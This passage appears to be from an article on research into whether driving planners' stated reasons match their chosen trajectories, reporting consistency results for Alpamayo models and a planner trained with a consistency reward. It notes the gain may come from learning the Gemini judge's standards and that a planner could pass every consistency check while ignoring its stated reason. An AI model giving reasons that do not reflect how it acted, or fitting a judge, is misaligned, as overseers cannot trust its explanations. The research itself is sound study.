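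Foutter and colleagues, including a researcher at NVIDIA, are more critical. They distinguish reasoning that improves driving from reasoning that reflects how the model chose its action. In 200 samples from Alpamayo models, reinforcement learning often improved the trajectory even when the model's stated reason stayed the same or got worse.

Foutter and colleagues therefore trained their own planner with an extra reward for reasons that fit the scene, follow logically and match the trajectory. On about 20,000 German scenes, 61.4% of its outputs were consistent throughout, compared with 43.4% for a planner trained only to reduce trajectory error. Its trajectory error was slightly higher (4.32 metres against 4.17). Gemini both judged consistency and labelled the examples used for the reward, so part of the gain may come from learning Gemini's standards. On the painted hazards, the new planner's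 reason and trajectory responded together in about five scenes, compared with three for Alpamayo 1.5. Foutter and colleagues also acknowledge that a planner could pass every consistency check and still compute its trajectory without using the reason.
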